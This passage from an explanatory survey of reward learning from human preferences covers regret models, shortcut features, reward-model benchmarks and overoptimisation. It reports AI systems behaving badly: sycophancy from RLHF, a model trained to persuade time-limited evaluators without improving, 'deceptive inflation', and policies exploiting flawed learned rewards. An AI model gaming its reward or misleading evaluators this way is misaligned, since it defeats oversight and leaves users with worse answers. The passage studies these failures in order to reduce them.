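Evaluators can have the same trouble when they can see everything but lack the time or knowledge to check it. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken view over a correct one. Training on such choices encourages *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Xing's terms, agreement with the user acts as a default. In experiments by Wen and colleagues in 2024, RLHF made a model better at persuading people with limited time that its answers were right, but no better at the task. Lang and colleagues cite that work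 as evidence that deceptive inflation happens in practice.

### Judging decisions instead of returns

Even attentive people who see everything may not judge clips by the reward collected in them. Suppose the cart is five minutes from a customer's door. In one two-minute clip it drives towards the door, and in another it drives away. Neither clip shows any lawn or people, so both earn a reward of −2. The Bradley–Terry model based on returns therefore predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but almost anyone would choose the one in which the cart gets closer.

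Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. When actions have predictable results, this is

regret = cost of the clip + lowest cost from where it ends − lowest cost from where it starts

Driving towards the door has a regret of 2 + 3 − 5 = 0, and driving away has a regret of 2 + 7 − 5 = 4. With a difference of 4, the same formula gives a 98 per cent chance of choosing the first clip. When chance affects the result, regret depends on the decision and not on luck, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

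Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people recruited online, who judged clips of a delivery agent in a grid world. The regret model predicted their choices better than the return model, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. However, the study used only one task, and the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they know little about the task.

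The choice of model also affects what a learner can infer from unlimited answers. If people judge equal-length clips by return, adding 2 to the reward for every minute doesn't change any answer. But it turns the cart's penalty of 1 per minute into a bonus of 1, so its best policy is never to arrive. Researchers often avoid this by giving every trip the same length. Knox and colleagues prove that if people answer based on regret instead, a learner with unlimited answers can recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

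*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by return. In the cart example, the learner would give a reward of 0 for each minute driving towards the door and −2 for each minute driving away. This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, so the best route to that door stays the same. But if the reward model doesn't take the destination as an input, it will still penalise driving away from that door when the cart has a delivery in the other direction.

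The two models agree when people compare complete trips that start in the same place and have predictable results, so the problem mainly concerns short clips like those Christiano and colleagues used. It may also matter less for language models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a proof that the main method for fine-tuning them follows from either assumption. As the paper's title suggests, a team can also try to get people to answer in ways that fit the model it plans to use.

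### Preferences as a stand-in for values

All these methods assume that a correct account of people's preferences is the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes this. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, which determines how the judgement should apply to new cases. If the owner prefers a trip that avoids a flower bed, they may care about flowers, a neighbour's property or a promise to that neighbour. Each reason could lead to a different rule about crossing a bed of weeds, and the preference alone doesn't show which rule is right.

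People may also have no fixed rate at which they trade some values against others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither and yet not consider them equal. If the two were equal, a slightly higher income in one country would make the person prefer it, but it may not. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it represents this kind of hesitation as a tie or a small difference.

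Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options by each of their values, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then decide. A system could keep a separate score for each value and leave some comparisons unresolved. For general-purpose assistants, they would target standards for what a good assistant does, agreed on by the people affected, instead of individual preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism and adds that current methods still treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

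This objection is weaker against the cart's reward than against a chatbot's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values against one another, and the cart's owner can easily trade minutes against metres of lawn. They also describe their arguments as brief and not decisive. Agreed standards would still require a way to check whether a response meets them. If that method relies on human judgement, people can miss a wrong dose as easily as before.

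### When an approximate model is enough

A wrong model of human choice can still produce the right ranking. If annotators pay equally little attention to every pair and have no defaults, the fitted differences all shrink by the same factor and the order of the options stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling people's comparisons also preserves the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every option, apart from some unusual distributions. Annotators' changing moods might meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because income affects how people value one particular answer.

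Lang and colleagues prove something similar for evaluators with a limited view. If a learner that knew the evaluators' beliefs exactly could identify the return from their answers, then a small error in its model of those beliefs causes only a small error in the return it infers. The result doesn't apply when the answers leave the return ambiguous, as with the missing footage. Skalse and Abate found no such guarantee for inverse reinforcement learning when the discount factor is slightly wrong.

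Random labelling mistakes are the easiest to overcome. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse direct preference optimisation and related methods when each label has the same chance ε of being reversed. If the two kinds of example are far apart in the language model's internal representation and there is enough data, the trained model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly even as ε approaches 50 per cent. For examples that are harder to separate, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Reversing 25 per cent of labels therefore multiplies this number by 4, and reversing 45 per cent, the error rate of the annotators who gave one-tenth attention to the wrong dose, multiplies it by 100.

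Im and Li tested this by training a model with 8 billion parameters on fairly clean data with some of the labels reversed. As they reversed more labels, accuracy fell later on the better-separated of two datasets, which the theory predicts. The noise levels are realistic, since Im and Li cite an estimate that 25 to 30 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. But the theory covers only random errors, so it doesn't apply when most annotators make the same mistake.

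## Shortcuts in reward models, and what accuracy tests miss

A reward model can learn the wrong reward even when every label is correct. If some feature nearly always accompanies good behaviour in the compared trips, the model may learn to reward that feature, and the policy may later learn to produce it without the good behaviour.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose the cart has a vibration sensor, and every metre of lawn in the recorded trips adds one unit of vibration. The owner dislikes driving on lawn and doesn't care about vibration, so the true penalties are 0.5 per metre of lawn and 0 per unit of vibration. But any two penalties that add up to 0.5 predict the same answers, so more comparisons of similar trips can't show which pair is correct. If the fitting procedure also penalises the squares of the coefficients, it will set both to 0.25, because that pair has the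 smallest sum of squares.

This reward makes mistakes only when one of the two features occurs without the other. If a gardener rolls the lawn on Map 2 flat, it no longer shakes the cart. The fitted cost of route E then falls from 32 to 12 + 0.25 × 40 = 22, which is below route D's 30, so the cart drives across 40 metres of grass. On a cobbled street, the same reward would make the cart take a detour of up to ten minutes to avoid 40 units of harmless vibration.

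A few trips over smooth grass would let the learner distinguish lawn from vibration. But if only one test pair in a thousand includes such a trip, a reward that confuses the two can still order 99.9 per cent of the pairs correctly.

Researchers call this kind of mistake *causal confusion*, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it *reward confusion* when it happens during reward learning. A policy can make a similar mistake even with a correct reward. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so a policy may learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

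### High accuracy and failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks. They took a policy that could already do each task, added random actions to produce attempts of varying quality, and used the task's true reward to label pairs of attempts. Each reward model learned from 52,326 pairs. They tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts, then trained new policies on the learned reward.

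| Task | Test accuracy | Success with true reward | Success with learned reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% | The arm folds and spins very fast |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% | The spoon moves towards or behind the head |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% | The end of the arm turns in circles |

The learned rewards were higher for these failures than for success. On the reaching task, the spinning policy had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. The reinforcement learning had therefore worked, and the fault was in the learned reward.

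In nearly all the recorded feeding trips, the spoon approached from the front, so its distance in front of the mouth was almost the same as its total distance from the mouth. The reward model learned to favour lower values of the distance in front. A spoon 5 centimetres behind the mouth is at −5 on this measure, so it scores better than a spoon at the mouth, which is at 0. On the reaching task, high joint speeds correlated slightly with high reward. The spinning arm moved much faster than in most of the recorded trips, so even a small reward for speed added up to a large return.

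Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't fix feeding, where the misused input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. For itch scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a proper scratch had occurred, but this again requires an expert to choose features.

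A reward model may also need inputs that the policy can do without. In a separate feeding test, policies succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model could observe the food, and 4 per cent when it couldn't. With the true reward, a policy that couldn't observe the food still succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

The number of comparisons makes this data look more varied than it is, since 324 trips are enough to form 52,326 pairs. The researchers also collected all the labels before training the policy. If they had collected labels repeatedly during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, a person would have had a chance to see the spinning arm and reject it. Tien and colleagues suggest that collecting labels this way may help, but they explored it only briefly.

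### Length as a shortcut in language models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that reward models for language often relied on answer length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human labels; Stack, which uses votes on technical questions; and RLCD, which has synthetic labels. They then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies against the reward models.

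| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

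The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the fitted rewards followed length closely. Most of the training pairs were hard for the reward models to learn. On the pairs they predicted most confidently, rightly or wrongly, they usually scored the longer answer higher.

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, it hardly rose. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. These policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did.

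Language models judged the comparisons, and they may favour long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the length-only policies' wins, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the policies' answers. Training on length seems to have changed other qualities of the answers too.

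The researchers then balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, this reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only to 0.62. Balancing worked better on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and won 57 per cent of comparisons against the standard PPO policy, even though the reward model's accuracy had fallen from 70 to 61.9 per cent.

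These results come from small models in 2023, but the problem has persisted. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model still tended to push a policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept answer length much more stable.

### Penalising several shortcuts at once

Length can be a useful signal when longer answers contain more information, and a model that stops using it may rely on another shortcut instead. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore target several features together. Their method, PRISM, measures length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and uses GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. It then changes the Bradley–Terry loss to

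loss = −average of log σ(r₁ − r₂ − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations)

Here r₁ is the reward for the preferred answer, r₂ is the reward for the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting K gives more influence to pairs that the shortcuts can't explain. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and each shortcut feature within a batch of answers.

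The first change increases the influence of an undecided pair by at most about 5 per cent, even with λ₁ at its highest value, 0.1, so the correlation penalty probably accounts for more of the method's effect. The method also depends on a good list of shortcuts, but the qualities that GPT-4o rates include creativity and helpfulness, which users may want.

PRISM scored 87.8 across four categories of RewardBench, a common test of reward models. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size averaged 84.7 across those categories, and the best earlier method for reducing shortcuts scored 87.0. PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, and policies trained with them won more often against GPT-4.

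The gains were smaller on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors without being misled by style. At its hardest level, the wrong answer has the more polished style. The first two rows of this table come from Ye and colleagues, and the others from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model, about 8 billion parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Llama) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
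| PRISM (Llama) | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 40M version) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

On the hard pairs, PRISM still scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so removing the average correlation with a shortcut doesn't ensure that the model recognises the better answer. The second-generation Skywork models did far better. Their developers used a large, carefully filtered dataset, though differences in the underlying language models may also have contributed.

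### What the benchmarks measure

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy on labelled pairs that it didn't see in training. These pairs usually come from the same source as the training data, so the same shortcuts work on both. Benchmarks use other sources. The original *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety.

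*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". About 70 per cent of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. In five of the areas, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The sixth area has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether all the correct answers score above the wrong ones, and whether the gap between right and wrong is larger than the gaps among the correct answers.

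Models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. In the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) came first with 84.1, but it scored only 66.3 on precise instructions. *R-Align* (2026) reports a higher score, 87.9 for Qwen3-14B, but describes its tests as pairwise, so the two numbers may not be comparable. Developers now often report results on several benchmarks. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses five, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

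### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the true reward is known, as in a simulated task, researchers can compare it with the learned one directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed this comparison because training a policy to test a reward takes a lot of computation and can mislead. The training may fail even though the reward is right, or succeed with a wrong reward that fails only when the environment changes, as the cart's swapped reward did once the city repaired the alley's gate.

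Their measure, EPIC, first removes potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, over a fixed mix of actions and next states, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces the reward r for a step from s to s′ with

r + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.1 for a correlation of 0.98 and 1 for exact opposites.

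Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the wrong reward is at most proportional to this distance. However, the bound includes a factor of 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 when γ is 0.99, so the distance must be tiny for the guarantee to be useful. The bound also gets looser if the chosen steps rarely include those the best policies take.

The choice of steps can even reverse the result. Tien and colleagues found that, on steps from the training data, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels, but that the rewards learned from clean labels were closer on steps visited by the trained policies.

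*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type gives a reliable guarantee relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Adding the same large S′-redistribution to a reward and its negative makes the two strongly correlated without changing how either ranks policies. For example, the redistribution could be a bonus when the alley's gate is open and an equal penalty when it is closed, with each equally likely. EPIC can therefore give a small distance between rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders.

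### Why an accurate reward can train a poor policy

A benchmark usually tests a reward model on answers from other language models, but in reinforcement learning the reward model scores the current policy's answers. It may rank the benchmark's answers well and the policy's answers badly, as happened with the spinning arm.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, with true rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A reward model that scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 has perfect accuracy, but the policy's average score rises by only 0.01 if it switches to always giving the best answer. Multiplying every score by a constant may not fix this in practice, because the model may also give extreme scores to answers the policy almost never produces.

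*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this separation by the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. In the example, the true rewards have a variance of about 0.107 and the compressed scores about 0.00007. When the variance is low, the gradient used to update the policy is close to zero. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to 1/variance^(1/3). Compressing the scores reduces the variance by a factor of 1,600, which raises this lower limit nearly twelvefold.

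They also prove that a simplified policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward and quickly from one that is nearly always inaccurate. The inaccurate reward could give one good answer a very high score and order all the others wrongly. The best reward also depends on the policy, because a large score difference doesn't help if the policy never produces the higher-scoring answer.

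To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several rewards. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true objective. Five of the rewards were learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the differences between its scores.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
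|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself did. After one pass, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the researchers tested only a few rewards and had built one to be accurate but slow. Longer training also favours accuracy, since the true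 reward may level off or fall when the learned one is wrong.

*Best-of-N sampling*, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, depends only on how the reward model orders the answers. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results with this method across 113 reward models. When they used 17 reward models for PPO, the benchmark helped identify the weak ones, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they had started from a different language model than the policy.

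Other studies have also found a gap between accuracy and usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. In *R-Align*, two language models had similar accuracy as judges, but the policy trained with one kept improving while the policy trained with the other collapsed in performance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting ranking errors by how much they harm training. This usually predicts results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation can still be weak.

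### The cost of a better test

A team can test its reward model on the policy's own answers, but it has to pay for new labels. With 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy of about 75 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 2.7 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 7,200 comparisons. At $2.28 each, the middle estimate in the earlier labelling budget, the smaller test costs about $2,300 and the larger one about $16,400. The team may have to repeat the test as training changes the policy's answers.

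The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate the policy's answers, but this requires computation for training as well as the evaluation itself. One run may not be enough, because a poor result could be due to the training settings, so Malik and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best policy for each reward model. They scored the policies with automatic benchmarks, which are cheaper than human judges but miss any qualities they weren't designed to measure.

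Reward variance is much easier to check than accuracy because it needs only sampled answers and the reward model's scores, not human labels. But it can't replace accuracy. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but its low accuracy kept that rise from producing a larger gain in the true reward.

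## What happens when a policy is trained against a learned reward

A reward model can score nearly every trip in its data correctly and still produce a bad policy, because training steers the policy toward the trips with the highest scores. Some of those trips are good and others are overrated, but training reinforces both.

Suppose the cart has 10 possible routes, each with a true cost of 20, and the reward model's cost estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the 10 estimates is about 17 on average. With 1,000 routes, the lowest estimate is about 13.5, but the true cost of that route is still 20. Searching more routes therefore increases the predicted saving without producing any real saving.

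A reward model is most likely to make large errors on answers unlike those in its labelled data, and training can push the policy towards such answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can raise its score under such a model by apologising when nothing has gone wrong, which few of the labelled answers may do. *Overoptimisation* is training against an imperfect reward until the policy's score rises while the true objective falls.

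### Measuring overoptimisation with a synthetic judge

Finding the point at which the true objective starts to fall would take a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they treated its scores as the true objective.

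The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

They used the *KL divergence* to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point. This is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the new policy than under the old one. It is measured in nats and is 0 for an unchanged policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 10 answers gives 1.4 nats.

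In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence and the starting score is 0, the curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. A higher α means the gold score rises faster at first, and a higher β means it starts to fall sooner. β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

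As an illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.2 for best-of-n sampling.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Divergence in nats | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The peak is at d = 2.5, but most of the gain comes much earlier. Going from 100 answers per prompt to 1,400 adds only 0.07 to the score. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-n sampling is fairly safe in this example. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further because each update starts from the previous policy. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

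The same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation for both methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to achieve a given improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score at its peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which proxy scores are less closely related to gold scores. Simple random error doesn't explain the fall. If true scores and errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer with a proxy score 2 points above average has a true score 1 point above average, on average, so further optimisation still helps.

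More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons worked substantially better. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

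These experiments leave out errors in the human labels. The gold model and the proxies may also make similar mistakes, which could make the proxies look more reliable than they would when judged by people. Gao and colleagues add that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

### How the peak depends on the number of labels

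Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of those answers is relevant to a given prompt. After M comparisons, a policy with an average divergence of at most K can gain no more than

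σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once the divergence K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons, when there are already many, justifies only about 0.69 nats of extra divergence.

Spending more on labels therefore brings strongly diminishing returns. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by 37 per cent. At $2.28 per comparison, the middle estimate in the earlier labelling budget, the smaller set would cost about $1,400 and the larger one $684,000.

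To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with each. With accurate labels, a linear function of √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in this peak, while a linear function of M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, the data couldn't distinguish √log M from log M. The pattern persisted when random errors changed about a third of the labels. But the study used no human labels, and it selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

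*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a training run in which the policy and its judge each had 4 billion parameters and the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from this judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate gold judge fell from 803 to 502. A second policy, trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge, peaked at 542 on the gold rating but was ahead of the first by step 460. According to the paper, the divergence between the judge's rating and the gold rating doesn't establish that people would find the answers worse.

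A similar decline occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of grading criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy's gold score on medical questions unlike those it was trained on peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, then fell while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted this family of methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that direct preference optimisation enforces its limit on divergence only at the best solution, so nothing actively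 keeps the policy close to its starting point during training.

### Why a low average error is not enough

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) for the result that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret after training. For example, suppose nearly all of a language model's answers to a prompt have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in 10,000 has a true reward of −5, but the reward model gives it 10. The average error is only 15/10,000 = 0.0015, yet the policy with the highest learned reward gives the bad answer every time.

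A penalty on the KL divergence changes this result. The table shows the effect of different penalty strengths, calculated with the formula for the optimal policy that underlies direct preference optimisation.

| Penalty strength | Share of bad answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −5 |
| 1 | 69% | −3.4 |
| 2 | 1.5% | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.07% | −0.004 |

A strong penalty makes a rare error almost harmless, but it would equally suppress an excellent answer that was just as rare and had the same learned reward. The penalty also protects less when the largest errors are bigger. If the reward model gave the bad answer a reward of 20 instead of 10, a penalty of 2 would again leave its share at 69 per cent.

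### Success and failure can rise together

Overoptimisation may be hard to notice if the policy also gets better at its task. Luo and colleagues trained a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. They used the simulator's records to check which drawer the robot had opened. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer without completing the task in 14.1 per cent.

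| Reward used for training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

Neither the success rate nor a standard accuracy test would have revealed the problem with the Robometer training. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure about 85 per cent of the time, but when the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Such failures had little effect on the overall figure because most failed attempts made little progress and were easy to recognise.

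The penalty formula from the previous section explains the result. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average learned reward is higher than the policy's overall average. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. Training replaced some of these other failures with successes and some with wrong-drawer failures, even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes.

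Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that a team can run before training. It requires 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Someone has to label the outcomes, and the team has to know which kind of failure to look for. The test was right in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube, and the test predicted that it would learn to stack a similar cube instead. The robot went from stacking the wrong cube in 20 per cent of attempts to doing so in 69 per cent.

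The correction in the last row of the table uses the simulator to return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original place, then scores new images of the scene, so opening the wrong drawer earns no credit. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent after ordinary Robometer training, but only to 10.8 per cent with the correction. The correction needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects.

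### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

A learned reward may work for the policy that trained alongside it but fail for another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing learned rewards and using them to train new policies from random starting points. Its main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with synthetic preference labels.

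They varied how much the first policy was trained between rounds of labelling, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Training the first policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because the well-practised policy produced mostly good clips, which left the reward model with too few comparisons of bad or mediocre behaviour to guide an untrained policy. Similarly, a reward learned from a skilled cart's trips might be little use to a new cart that still runs into hedges. Practice had no significant effect of this kind in their simpler grid tasks, so the problem depends on the task.

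Training a new policy on a learned reward can succeed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct an existing reward function, and new policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for both.

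These failures weaken the case for learning a reusable reward instead of copying behaviour. A team may need new labels when it changes the policy's starting point or trains it for longer, even if people's preferences have stayed the same.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty needs no new labels, but it may have little more effect than stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

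Stopping early avoids the later decline. In the run with the reasoning judge, stopping at step 320 would have kept a gold rating of 803 instead of 502. But the learned reward keeps rising, so the team can't use it to decide when to stop and needs some other measure of the true objective. Collecting 1,000 human comparisons at each of ten checkpoints would cost $22,800 at the earlier price.

There was no safe point at which to stop training the drawer robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point, so gentler optimisation only slowed the increase.

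### Ensembles and pessimism

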